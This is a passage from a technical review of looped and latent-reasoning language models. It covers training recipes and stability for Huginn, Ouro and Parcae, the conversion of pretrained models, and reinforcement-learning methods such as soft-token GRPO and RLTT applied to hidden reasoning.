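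Looping can also make stored facts easier to combine. To answer "Who is the teacher of the instructor of A?", a model must find A's instructor, B, and then B's teacher. If an ordinary model identifies B at layer 10 but stores the fact about B's teacher only at layer 5, it can't look that fact up in the same pass. A looped model runs layer 5 again on the next loop, so it can look the fact up then. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments on questions that chain three facts, models with more loops needed fewer training examples to learn the task.

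Later work with larger models finds the same pattern. *SanSi* (2026) tests a looped model on puzzles that need an exact number of dependent steps. On one type of puzzle, the model handled 3 steps with one loop, 6 with two and 11 with four, although its training puzzles needed at most 8. Qwen3.5-4B, which has three times as many parameters and makes a single pass, managed 3 steps after the same training, but it scored 1.8 points higher than the looped model on a broader mix of tasks. *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Looping* likewise finds that looping helps most with multi-step reasoning and little with multiple-choice questions that depend on knowledge.

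*Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (2026) tried to make up for the missing storage. In models of about 200 million parameters, looping improved performance on mathematics but did little for common-sense tasks. Adding banks of extra learned parameters that the model could retrieve information from showed some promise in narrowing that gap.

Geiping and colleagues ran a more direct test, but it provides weak evidence. When they supplied a relevant fact with each OpenBookQA question, Huginn's score rose from 38.2% to 49.2%, which they took to mean that the model reasons well but has memorised little. But Pythia-12B, an ordinary model, gained more, from 35.4% to 48.0%.

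### Small puzzle solvers

Two very small looped networks that are not language models attracted attention in 2025. They take in a whole Sudoku, maze or coloured grid and revise their answer over many loops. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), from the company Sapient Intelligence, has 27 million parameters in two modules, one of which updates more often than the other. It scored about 40% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs that test, replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size and found little difference. An outer loop that sends the result back for another round of refinement mattered much more, particularly during training. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau developed at Samsung, dropped the hierarchy and used one two-layer network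 with 7 million parameters. It scored about 45% on the same test. Both results are now dated, and Raschka gives GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the series, as 99.9%.

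## Training looped language models

Developers training a looped model must decide how many loops to run at each training step, how many of those loops to backpropagate through, and which loops' predictions to score. They also have to keep the hidden state usable after the same layers have changed it many times. Huginn and Ouro differ on nearly all of these choices.

The losses below are averages of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the correct next token. A fall of 0.01 means that *p* is typically about 1% higher, for instance 0.303 instead of 0.300.

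### Random loop counts in Huginn

Geiping and colleagues kept changing the loop count during training, so that Huginn couldn't come to depend on one particular number. They drew each count *r* from

τ ~ *N*(log 32 − 1/8, 1/2)

*r* ~ Poisson(exp(τ)) + 1

Here τ is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1/2, and *r* is a whole number drawn at random around exp(τ). The average is 33 loops, but about half the draws are below 30 and roughly one in twenty is above 64.

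*Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (2026) compares fixed and random counts in small models. The table gives the loss on held-out text.

| Loops in training | 1 loop in testing | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 5.685 | 3.055 | 3.288 | 3.668 | 4.970 | – |
| Random, 1 to 6 | 3.229 | 3.079 | 3.048 | 3.041 | 3.045 | 3.059 |

The model trained with a fixed loop count is slightly better than the one trained with random counts at two loops, and much worse at any other number. With random counts, the loss is almost flat from three to eight loops, although training never used more than six. Training with random counts was about a third slower because the model ran more loops on average.

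Tracing the error back through every loop takes memory for each one, as it does for each of Coconut's thoughts. The number of loops sometimes exceeds 64, so the memory needed would vary greatly between training steps. Geiping and colleagues therefore traced the error through only the last eight loops, so a step with 60 loops needs no more memory for this than a step with ten. The opening layers still learn at every step because their output enters every loop.

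The full run covered 795 billion tokens, weighted towards code and mathematics, on the Frontier supercomputer in the United States. The budget allowed only one such run, and the researchers did not lower the learning rate towards the end, a step that usually improves a model. Huginn's scores therefore probably understate what the design can do.

### Two failed runs

In small tests, almost any way of setting up Huginn's layers worked, but the first full-size attempt soon stopped improving. Each loop mixed the token positions together a little more, until the hidden states for all the tokens in a text were nearly identical. On the marble problem, the model would have held nearly the same vector for "red" as for "6". Geiping and colleagues trace this failure to the initial weights.

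They then rescaled the embeddings, used a learned matrix to combine the state with the input, and switched to a more conventional form of normalisation, which sets vectors to a standard size. The model recovered within 150 steps and seemed to be training normally, but the core had learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, so the model's predictions were equally good with one loop and with 32.

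The successful run kept the matrix and the rescaling but went back to normalising the state both before each operation and after adding its result. It also used a lower learning rate, which the paper reports inconsistently as 4 × 10⁻⁵ in its account of the failures and 5 × 10⁻⁴ in its list of settings. Training then continued for about 750 billion tokens without notable loss spikes. Several things changed between runs, so we can't tell how much each fix contributed.

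### Ouro's loss over every loop

Zhu and colleagues used a fixed loop count for Ouro and scored the prediction after every loop. Each prediction counts in proportion to the probability that the exit gate would stop there:

*L* = Σₜ *p*ₜℓₜ − β*H*(*p*)

ℓₜ is the loss after loop *t*, *p*ₜ is the exit probability, and *H*(*p*) is the entropy of the exit probabilities, which is highest when every exit is equally likely.

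Without the entropy term, the gate tends to put all its probability on the last loop. Later loops usually predict slightly better, so the gate shifts probability towards them. They then get more of the training and improve further, so the gate shifts still more probability to them.

The entropy term counteracts this. With the losses held fixed, the formula is lowest when *p*ₜ is proportional to exp(−ℓₜ/β). If the losses after loops one to four are 3.30, 3.00, 2.95 and 2.94, and β is 0.1, the best exit probabilities are about 1%, 22%, 36% and 40%. If β were zero, the fourth loop would get all the probability, even though its loss is only 0.01 lower than the third's.

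Ouro trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, almost ten times as many as Huginn. For the first 3 trillion, the model ran eight loops, and the loss repeatedly spiked. Zhu and colleagues suspected that small disturbances were growing as the error signal passed back through so many loops. They cut the number of loops to four, reduced β from 0.1 to 0.05 and raised the batch size. At this point they also made the larger Ouro by duplicating the 24 layers of the smaller one.

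In *Closing the Loop*, Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues (2026) trained a model with Ouro's architecture on 310 billion tokens, using four loops from the start. The gate sometimes failed in the opposite direction, learning early on to exit after the first loop. The later loops then received almost no training, and the model became an ordinary transformer. With β at 0.05 and a full learning rate from the beginning, the gate was still stuck when the run ended after 2,267 steps. Raising β to 0.15 let it recover within about 1,000 steps, and combining this with a learning-rate warmup prevented the collapse.

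This problem was not visible in the training loss while it was happening, just as Huginn's second run had looked normal at first. Developers therefore need to check separately that the extra loops are helping.

After the main training, Zhu and colleagues froze Ouro's other weights and trained the gate alone. Its target probability of continuing is

*w* = σ(50(*I* − 0.005))

where *I* is the amount by which the latest loop reduced the loss, or zero if the loss didn't fall. An improvement of 0.05 gives a target of 0.90. No improvement gives 0.44, so the gate never gets a strong signal to stop, even when another loop is useless.

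*Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (2026) finds that tokens in the pretrained Ouro models mostly exit at loop two or three, depending on the threshold, and usually at a similar depth to their neighbours. The paper attributes this to the entropy term, which pushes each token's exit probabilities towards the same even spread across loops. A better rule would apply that pressure only to the average across tokens, so that easy tokens could exit early and hard ones late.

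The choice of which layers to loop also matters. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared models with 730 million parameters, all trained on the same 336 billion tokens and with an effective depth of 112 layers. Repeating only the middle layers, as Huginn does, instead of the whole stack raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 20.8% to 32.8% and on GSM8K from 55.0% to 62.0%, but brought no consistent gain on tests of stored knowledge. Also feeding the input back in at each loop improved coding and tasks that depend on details in the prompt, but lowered MATH-500 accuracy to 29.2%. Huginn's random starting state brought no consistent benefit.

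### Why the state grows or collapses

Suppose the hidden state is a single number, and each loop computes

*h*ₜ₊₁ = *ah*ₜ + 1

where the 1 stands for the input. If *a* is 0.5 and the state starts at zero, it goes to 1, 1.5 and 1.75 and settles at 2. If *a* is 1, it reaches 32 after 32 loops and keeps growing. If *a* is 1.1, it passes 200.

The error signal is multiplied by *a* each time it goes back through the loop. Over 32 passes, it grows 21-fold when *a* is 1.1 and shrinks to less than a billionth when *a* is 0.5. This helps explain why a stable loop can learn from only its last few passes, since the earlier ones would contribute almost nothing. But *a* can also be too small. At zero, each pass discards the work of the one before, much as Huginn did in its second failed run.

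Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, write a real looped model in a similar form:

*h*ₜ₊₁ = *Āh*ₜ + *B̄e* + *R̄*(*h*ₜ, *e*)

The matrix *Ā* carries over the old state, the matrix *B̄* brings in the input *e*, and *R̄* is everything the transformer layers add. If we ignore *R̄*, *Ā* has the same role as *a*, and the state settles if the spectral radius of *Ā* (the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues) is below 1. Adding the input to the state makes the spectral radius exactly 1, while Huginn's learned matrix can give it any value.

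In experiments on a Huginn-like model without the extra normalisation, the runs that failed had learned a spectral radius of 1 or more, and the successful ones stayed below 1. Parcae, the design that Prairie and colleagues propose, makes larger values impossible. Its *Ā* is a diagonal matrix with entries

*ā* = exp(−Δ exp(α))

where α is learned and Δ is a learned positive step size. With α at 0 and Δ at 0.5, *ā* is 0.61, and every other choice of α also gives a number between 0 and 1.

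The unmodified model failed to train at learning rates of 4 × 10⁻⁴ and above. With Huginn's normalisation, it trained at 4 × 10⁻⁴ but failed at 6 × 10⁻⁴ and above. Parcae trained at every rate tested, up to 10⁻³. Prairie and colleagues also normalise the input and draw a separate loop count for each text in a batch, whereas Huginn used one count for many texts at once. In a model with 140 million parameters, drawing separate counts reduced the loss from 8.99 to 3.38 with one loop and barely changed it with eight loops.

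Parcae's guarantee covers only the linear part of the loop, and the transformer layers in *R̄* could still destabilize the state. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) study the whole loop in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*. They trained a one-layer model to add four-digit numbers in four loops, then ran it for many more.

The result depended on where the model normalised its state. When it normalised only each operation's input or output, the state could keep growing, and accuracy held until a little past four loops, then collapsed. When it normalised the state after each addition, the state stayed bounded but settled at values that gave wrong answers. Adding separate opening and closing layers changed neither pattern. Random loop counts often kept accuracy up for longer but did not remove the underlying problem.

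Yang and colleagues' remedy, STARS, trains the state to settle at a useful value, or fixed point, which another loop would leave unchanged. Near a fixed point, small errors shrink if the spectral radius of the Jacobian *J* is below 1. *J* is the matrix that describes how a small change in the state before a loop affects the state after it. It is far too large to analyse directly, so they estimate the direction *v* in which it stretches the state most and penalise the stretching:

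*L* = 0.9 *L*(prediction) + 0.1 ‖*Jv*‖²

They apply this at random loop counts. The condition is local, so different questions can still lead to different fixed points. Ouro needs these different fixed points because it doesn't re-inject the input.

On addition, the model with STARS stayed at 100% however many loops it ran. The researchers also fine-tuned the smaller Ouro on 400,000 mathematics problems and averaged its accuracy over five tests:

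| Version of Ouro 1.4B | 2 loops | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 64.5% | 67.4% | 55.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.3% | 70.5% | 53.0% |
| Fine-tuning with STARS | 66.9% | 74.2% | 65.6% |

Accuracy drops half as much from four loops to eight with STARS as with ordinary fine-tuning, and peak accuracy is higher. But accuracy with STARS is still lower at eight loops than at two, so the state in a full language model hasn't settled as it did for addition.

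### Converting an existing model

Developers can also start from a pretrained model and train it to loop. The model's first layer was not trained to take hidden states as input, which is also the case in Coconut. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* treats this mismatch as a central problem, along with preserving the original model's abilities.

*Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025), by Sean McLeish and colleagues, introduced a curriculum that gradually moves to the final range of loop counts. *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) uses the same curriculum to train converted models with average loop counts of 4, 8 and 32.

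Two of McLeish's converted models became slightly more accurate with more loops on Yang and colleagues' five mathematics tests. The one based on Llama 3.2 went from 15.8% with two loops to 19.6% with eight, and the one based on OLMo 2 went from 17.6% to 21.6%. Neither had Ouro's sharp drop in accuracy, but both scored far below Ouro. Yang and colleagues didn't test the original models, so their results don't show whether conversion helped.

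Marchenko and colleagues provide that comparison. They first ran the whole of Qwen3-1.7B-Base three times in a row and trained it further. The second and third loops stayed slightly worse than the first, by about 0.01 and 0.02 in loss. They then mixed the original embedding *e* back in before each later loop:

*z*ₜ = *we* + (1 − *w*)*h*ₜ₋₁

The mixing weight *w* is a single learned number that starts at 0.99. With this change, the later loops finished about 0.02 better than the first.

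Training also had to keep the exit after every loop in use. In one run the gate stopped using the middle loop, whose loss rose to about 10. To prevent this, Marchenko and colleagues compute 5% of the prediction loss as an equal average over the three loops, so each loop always has a weight of at least 0.05/3, or about 1.7%. Separate small adapters for each loop, which earlier conversions had relied on, made no consistent difference.

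After 60 billion tokens of further training, the converted model scored 71.0% on GSM8K with two loops, compared with 66.6% for the original model after the same training. The score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose from 30.8% to 34.5%. The looped model scored higher on nine of eleven tests, though most of the gains were small. On a second data mixture, mainly web text, the gains stayed within about two points. A third loop added almost nothing to the scores. The conversion took less than 1% of the computation used to pretrain Qwen3-1.7B.

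Before training their 3-billion-parameter model on 28 trillion tokens, the Nanbeige developers tried both looping from the start of pretraining and converting a finished model. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* reports that looping from the start worked significantly better, but gives no figures. The developers suggest that layers need the whole of pretraining to adapt to repeated use.

Marchenko and colleagues also saw a larger gain from training a looped model from scratch than from converting an existing one. The looped model trained from scratch scored 83.3% on GSM8K, 14 points above an ordinary model with the same number of parameters and the same training data, while conversion added about 4 points. However, the two experiments used different models and data, and the model looped from the start needed about four times as much computation per token as the ordinary one. Nanbeige's finding is compatible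 with the gains from conversion. A lab planning a new model may do better to loop from the start, while one that already has a good model can improve it with little additional training.

### Running more loops than in training

Recurrent depth would be especially useful if people could give a finished model more loops whenever a problem was hard. Prairie and colleagues tested this by training Parcae models with average counts from 2 to 12 and running them for up to 24 loops. The loss followed

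*L*(*T*) = *L*∞ + *Z* exp(−*zT*)

where *T* is the number of loops, *L*∞ is a floor that no number of loops can beat, *Z* sets the size of the possible improvement, and *z* sets how fast it arrives.

One of their 140-million-parameter models, trained with an average of eight loops, had losses of 3.28 with one loop, 2.97 with four and 2.95 with eight. Solving for the three constants gives

*L*(*T*) = 2.9495 + 0.835 exp(−0.926*T*)

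| Loops | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 3.28 | 3.08 | 3.00 | 2.97 | 2.95 | 2.95 | 2.95 |

Each loop removes about 60% of the remaining gap between the loss and its floor. The second loop lowers the loss by 0.20, the fourth lowers it by 0.03, and all the loops after the eighth would together lower it by about 0.0005. Three constants will nearly always fit three points, so this example only illustrates the law. The evidence for the law is the researchers' fits to many more loop counts.

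Training with more loops lowers the floor but slows the approach to it. In the combined law that Prairie and colleagues fitted, the exponent is −*zT*/μ, where μ is the average number of loops in training and *z* is now the same for every model. In the example, 2.5% of the original gap *Z* remains after four loops. Had the same model trained with an average of 16 loops, 16% of its gap would remain after four. A model trained for many loops therefore has to run many loops to justify the compute used to train it.

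Huginn's results do not necessarily contradict this law. Geiping and colleagues report 47.2% on GSM8K with 64 loops, twice the average they aimed for in training, compared with 42.1% for the main model with 32. But the higher score comes from a version that averages the weights of many checkpoints, which often improves scores by itself. About one in twenty of the loop counts drawn during training was also above 64, so 64 loops was within the range Huginn was trained on.

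Other evidence suggests that Huginn usually needs fewer than 32 loops. *Late Entry in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a faster way of running the model with 16 loops and reports no statistically significant loss of accuracy on four tests.

Ouro was trained with a fixed number of loops, and its accuracy falls when it runs more. Training with random loop counts and using stability methods make the extra loops less harmful, but running more loops than in training still hasn't produced large gains. Prairie and colleagues note that earlier researchers did find such gains on small synthetic tasks, where the same procedure can continue for longer.

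### Why large models use fewer loops

The usual loop count fell from 32 in Huginn to four in Ouro and two in Nanbeige4.2-3B, even as the number of training tokens grew from 0.8 trillion to 28 trillion. The loop count fell partly because each loop in the newer models repeats the whole stack of layers, while each loop in Huginn repeats only four layers.

Each added loop takes as much computation as the last, on every training token, but brings a smaller gain. When Marchenko and colleagues tried eight loops, the fifth to eighth changed the loss by about 0.01 or less. Zhu and colleagues reduced the number of loops for stability, which also halved the computation per token for the remaining 4.7 trillion training tokens. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that each extra loop also adds latency for users and normally needs its own key-value cache.

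*How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) tests up to 32 loops in models of 70 to 500 million parameters and also finds diminishing gains as loops are added. The best number of loops still depends on the training recipe. *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) tests mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. With a recipe designed for stability, four loops beat two and three at nearly equal computation, and five or six did about as well as four. When computation could grow with the loop count, 12 loops gave the highest average score. Models trained with simpler recipes did worse than a model without loops, even at low loop counts, so some of the earlier preference for two loops may reflect unstable training.

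## Reinforcement learning on unwritten reasoning

Developers now train models that write out their reasoning largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This method should suit latent reasoning, because it doesn't require examples of good hidden states. But the standard version adjusts the probabilities of sampled tokens, and hidden states normally have no sampling probability to adjust.

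### Why the method needs sampled tokens

A common version is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model makes *G* attempts at a question *x*, and attempt *i* gets a reward *r*ᵢ of 1 if its answer is right and 0 otherwise. Its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

and training moves the model's weights in the direction

(1/*G*) Σᵢ (1/*n*ᵢ) Σₜ *A*ᵢ ∇log *p*(*y*ᵢₜ | *x*, earlier tokens)

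where *y*ᵢₜ is token *t* of attempt *i* and *n*ᵢ is the number of tokens in that attempt. (The full method also limits how far the model can move in one update.)

Suppose two of eight attempts at the marble problem reach 29. Those two have an advantage of 1.73 and the other six have −0.58, so the update favours the tokens in the successful attempts. If the successful attempts contain "7×5" where the others contain "7+5", the model becomes more likely to multiply. If all eight attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

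Coconut computes the same continuous thoughts every time it sees the same question. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) points out that all the probability at a latent position sits on a single vector, so the formula has no usable log *p* term there. The answer's tokens are still sampled, and their gradient can in principle pass back through the thoughts. But Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, note that this takes a lot of memory, as in Coconut's original training. It also provides no exploration of the hidden reasoning, because all eight attempts would share the same thoughts and could differ only in their written answers.

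### Adding noise to soft tokens

Butt and colleagues start from soft tokens, the weighted mixtures of word embeddings used in Soft Thinking, and add random noise to each one:

*ũ*ₜ = *u*ₜ + σε

Here *u*ₜ is the mixture, ε is drawn from a standard normal distribution and σ sets the amount of noise. The noisy input now has a probability density, whose logarithm is

log *p*(*ũ*ₜ) = −‖*ũ*ₜ − *u*ₜ‖² / 2σ² + constant

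In the earlier example, the mixture of "times", "multiplied" and "minus" was (1.4, 0.6). Suppose noise moves it to (1.6, 0.5). The update then shifts the model's own mixture towards (1.6, 0.5) if that attempt has a positive advantage, and away from it if the advantage is negative. The model can therefore learn from reward alone, without written solutions, and chains can run to hundreds of soft tokens, whereas Coconut used about six thoughts.

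The researchers trained Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters using ordinary words, soft tokens, or "fuzzy" tokens, which are nearly pure single-word embeddings plus noise. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500. The first figure in each cell is for a single answer, with the most likely word chosen at each step, and the second is the share of problems for which at least one of 32 sampled attempts was right.

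| Model and training problems | Before training | Words | Fuzzy tokens | Soft tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, MATH | 38.0% / 82.0% | 49.1% / 78.7% | 48.5% / 81.5% | 44.5% / 82.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, MATH | 29.0% / 81.0% | 59.0% / 83.6% | 58.1% / 84.4% | 54.7% / 84.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 44.4% / 79.8% | 20.2% / 45.4% | 44.6% / 83.1% | 44.7% / 83.9% |

Butt and colleagues describe single-answer accuracy as broadly comparable across the three methods, though soft tokens score more than 4 points below words in the first two rows. The advantage of soft tokens when the model gets 32 attempts comes mostly from preserving variety. On Llama 3.2 3B, training on words lowered the 32-attempt score from 82.0% to 78.7%, while soft tokens left it almost unchanged. In the last row, training on words badly damaged the larger model's performance on problems harder than those it trained on,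 and noisy training avoided this.

All these scores come from models that wrote ordinary words at test time, which generally worked best regardless of how the model was trained. The soft tokens therefore helped in training, but the finished model reasons in text. The concurrent paper *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (2025) also uses mixtures mainly to widen exploration during training, and its trained models then generate ordinary words.

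*SofT-GRPO* keeps the soft tokens at test time. It objects to adding noise directly to the mixture, because a vocabulary has far more words than an embedding has dimensions. Many different sets of word probabilities can produce the same noisy vector, so the reward doesn't identify which probability should change. SofT-GRPO instead adds Gumbel noise to each word's log-probability before mixing. The training system records each noisy value *g*ₖ, and its log-density is

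−(*g*ₖ − log *p*ₖ) − exp(−(*g*ₖ − log *p*ₖ))

which depends directly on the probability *p*ₖ of word *k*. On three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, SofT-GRPO beat GRPO on written reasoning by an average of 0.13 points for one attempt and 2.19 points for 32.

### Rewarding continuous thoughts

Researchers have also added randomness to Coconut's raw hidden states. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested normally distributed noise and found that Coconut improved significantly at a suitable noise level. *Dropout-GRPO* (2026) uses dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, while the model generates, so each attempt produces slightly different thoughts. *SLPO* (2026) also uses dropout and adds a surrogate policy to stand in for the missing token probabilities. *Latent Path Exploration via Potential-Guided Subtrajectory Balance* (2026) trains the model to produce a distribution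 over next thoughts, so the randomness is learned.

Training can still be unstable when each thought has a probability. *Latent-GRPO* (2026) identifies three problems: noise can push a thought outside the range of vectors the model can use, noisy sampling makes the updates inaccurate, and fitting several correct hidden paths at once can do harm. The last problem resembles one Deng and colleagues found with squared error, where training towards two good solutions can produce an average that matches neither. Latent-GRPO discards invalid samples, restricts the noise to one direction and selects a single correct path for the first latent token. The paper reports stable gains and much shorter reasoning chains than GRPO on written reasoning.

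A reward at the end also doesn't show whether the hidden thoughts or the written answer caused a mistake. *Latent Thought Credit* (2026) samples several answers after each set of hidden thoughts and scores the thoughts by the average reward of those answers. If three of four answers are right, the thoughts score 0.75, and the wrong answer is penalised separately.

Other designs train the model with reinforcement learning to decide when to reason in hidden states. In *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence*, the model samples the markers that start and end each stretch of latent reasoning, so those decisions have ordinary token probabilities. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) similarly trains agents to choose between latent reasoning and acting through text.

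Higher rewards after training don't prove that the thoughts have improved. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) trained a chess model with latent thoughts and then applied reinforcement learning. Both before and after reinforcement learning, the researchers replaced the thoughts with a fixed vector or with noise of the same size, and found no evidence that the model relied on the thoughts' content. Any gains from reinforcement learning seem to have come from changes to the model's weights that would help with or without the thoughts.

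### Keeping a sampled word in the chain

A model can also keep sampling words and pass some hidden information along with them. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Latent Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, compute the next input as

*u*ₜ₊₁ = *a* ⊙ *e*(*x*ₜ₊₁) + √(1 − *a*²) ⊙ (*i* ⊙ *s*ₜ₊₁)

where *e*(*x*ₜ₊₁) is the sampled word's embedding, *s*ₜ₊₁ is a soft token computed from the previous hidden state, and *a* and *i* are learned gates. Training starts with *a* close to 1, so the input is almost an ordinary word. At 0.99, the soft token's weight is at most 0.14. The model then learns how much more to let in, and in their experiments the hidden share rose steadily.

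Sampling words makes the attempts differ and provides the probabilities that GRPO uses, so its formula needs little change. The probability of each word also depends on the earlier hidden inputs. Those inputs change whenever the weights do, so the researchers use each attempt for only one update.

Qwen2.5 1.5B produced nonsense and earned no reward when raw hidden states were fed back instead. Soft tokens without a sampled word performed comparably for a few hundred steps, but then the rewards collapsed and recovered only slowly.

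The table shows average single-attempt accuracy on five question-answering tests, for which the model received retrieved documents, and on five mathematics and science tests. PPO is an older reinforcement learning method that trains a second network to estimate the expected reward.

| Tests and model | PPO | GRPO | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 30.7% | 26.1% | 33.7% |
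| Question answering, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.1% | 36.7% | 38.0% |
| Mathematics and science, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0% | 60.7% | 61.7% |
| Mathematics and science, Qwen2.5 3B | 68.2% | 69.1% | 70.0% |

The hybrid method's 1.5B scores use the best gate setting for each test. With a single setting for all tests, it averages 32.4% to 32.9% on question answering and 60.8% to 61.4% on mathematics and science, depending on the setting. Its gain over GRPO on mathematics and science is then 0.1 to 0.7 points.

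### Scoring hidden trajectories

In *Latent Thinking Optimization*, Du, Dong and Ning (2025) choose among several series of hidden states without changing the model's weights. They use Huginn, which starts its loops from random noise and so can produce a different series on each attempt. They train a small classifier on five attempts per training problem to predict whether a series will lead to a correct answer.

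At test time, the system draws several trajectories, scores each one and accepts a candidate with probability

exp((*r* − *r*_max)/β)

where *r* is the candidate's score and *r*_max is the best score in the group. If the best trajectory scores 0.9 and β is 0.1, one that scores 0.6 has a 5% chance of acceptance. A very small β would always pick the top score, which works badly if the classifier makes mistakes.

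| Model and test | One attempt | Majority vote | Selection by the scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn, GSM8K | 32.6% | 33.3% | 38.5% |
| Huginn, SVAMP | 51.7% | 51.1% | 53.8% |
| Huginn, MBPP (short programs) | 27.8% | 28.8% | 29.9% |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 36.8% | 52.9% | 56.5% |

The classifier distinguished correct from incorrect trajectories almost perfectly on SVAMP, yet selection added only about 2 points. One likely reason is that Huginn's attempts at the same problem are too alike. Geiping and colleagues had found that different random starts lead to similar states. Majority voting also does little for Huginn, while it adds 16 points for Mistral, an ordinary model. The classifier may also be good at telling easy problems from hard ones, which doesn't help it choose between two attempts at the same problem.

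Du and colleagues did not compare their method with reinforcement learning. A scorer can also supply rewards for training. Williams and Tureci (2026) describe one such method from 2025, LSRL, in *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome*. LSRL decodes Huginn's state into text after each loop and has GPT-4.1 nano grade the text. This raised GSM8K accuracy by 4.27 points, but every training step requires the extra decoding and calls to another model.

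### Two failed attempts with Ouro

Ouro-Thinking writes its reasoning in sampled words, so GRPO applies to it without added noise. But Zhu and colleagues got no significant gain from GRPO or its variant DAPO after fine-tuning.

They mainly blame the exit gate, because fast generation software expects every token to take the same path through the model. Their first attempt generated text with all four loops, then calculated the loss at the loop where the gate would have stopped. The training signal therefore came from a different prediction than the one that had produced the token. Their second attempt used four loops for both generation and training. This removed the mismatch and training ran normally, but accuracy still didn't exceed the fine-tuned model's. They suggest that small models that have already had so much fine-tuning may have little left to gain.

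### Rewarding every loop

Williams and Tureci have a different explanation. GRPO's formula contains only the last loop's prediction, so the reward reaches the earlier loops indirectly, by backpropagation through the later ones. Ouro can make a prediction after every loop, and their method, RLTT, replaces the last loop's log *p* with a weighted sum over all of them:

Σₜ ωₜ log *p*ₜ(*y*)

Here *p*ₜ(*y*) is the probability that loop *t* assigns to the sampled token *y*, and the weights ωₜ sum to 1. If a successful attempt contains "×", training raises the probability of "×" after the first loop as well as the fourth. The main experiments use weights from the exit gate, but equal weights worked about as well.

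Both methods used the same MATH problems for 140 training steps, with 32 problems per step, eight attempts at each problem and at most 2,048 tokens per attempt. The table shows results for the larger Ouro-Thinking model. The last row gives the scores Zhu and colleagues reported for that model before any reinforcement learning.

| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | BeyondAIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
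| Before | 75.6% | 13.3% | 5.0% | 18.7% |
| GRPO | 79.0% | 16.7% | 6.0% | 19.7% |
| RLTT | 86.0% | 33.3% | 16.0% | 38.4% |
| Before, in the Ouro paper | – | 64.7% | 39.0% | 52.7% |

Williams and Tureci limited answers to 2,048 or 3,072 tokens, which explains most of the difference between the first and last rows. Under such limits, a model can gain a lot just by finishing sooner, and RLTT made answers much shorter. On MATH-500, its lead over GRPO fell from 36 points with a 1,024-token limit to 9 points with a 4,096-token limit. Williams and Tureci consider token efficiency the main benefit. They also report that RLTT's accuracy rises faster than GRPO's as the number of sampled attempts grows, especially on the two hard competition tests.

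RLTT needs more memory than GRPO, but its shorter answers cut total training time by 10%. RLTT also makes the early loops more useful. With only two loops, the RLTT model scored 81.2% on MATH-500, compared with 66.2% for the GRPO model.

RLTT's gains did not replicate in a different setting. *Beyond the Last Loop* (2026) ran the released RLTT code on the smaller Ouro-Thinking model with another set of training problems. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by 10.99 points, while 100 steps of GRPO raised it from 61.15% to 62.32%. After RLTT, the first loop's predictions were also much less varied, with entropy at 23% of its original value. RLTT trains that loop to match tokens sampled from the last one, which may make it too certain too early. The paper proposes adding a per-token training signal from a teacher extrapolated from the looped model's own predictions.

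Other developers vary where they apply the reward or how many loops it covers. *LoopRPT* (2026) applies reinforcement learning during pretraining, and *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a looped model whose 200-step reinforcement learning stage tends to give harder prompts more loops.

### Comparisons at equal compute

No method that replaces words with raw hidden states has yet been shown to match reinforcement learning on written reasoning at equal compute. Soft tokens come closest. Like words, they take one pass per position, and Butt and colleagues report minimal extra compute. On models of at most 7 billion parameters, SofT-GRPO leads GRPO by 0.13 points on single attempts, which is effectively a tie. The hybrid method also matches or slightly beats GRPO on small models, but it still writes a chain of words.

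Williams and Tureci compared the looped model Ouro 2.6B after RLTT with Qwen3-4B after GRPO. Ouro scored 26.7% on AIME 2026 and Qwen scored 3.3%, but Ouro used 2.63 times as much computation per token. With the same total computation, Qwen could have written roughly 8,000 tokens instead of 3,072. The extra tokens would probably have helped it a great deal, since Qwen3-4B scored 3.3% on AIME 2024 under the 3,072-token limit and 61.3% in Zhu and colleagues' tests.

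## What theory says hidden steps can compute

Written steps, loops and continuous thoughts all let a model perform more dependent steps than a single forward pass allows. Hidden steps can finish in far fewer rounds than written ones when much of the work can be done in parallel. Written steps may have an advantage on problems that need random numbers, because the model samples each word at random.

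These results concern what a model could compute with ideal weights, which training may never produce. They describe how the number of steps grows with the input length *n*, and many depend on unproved conjectures in complexity theory.

### What written steps add

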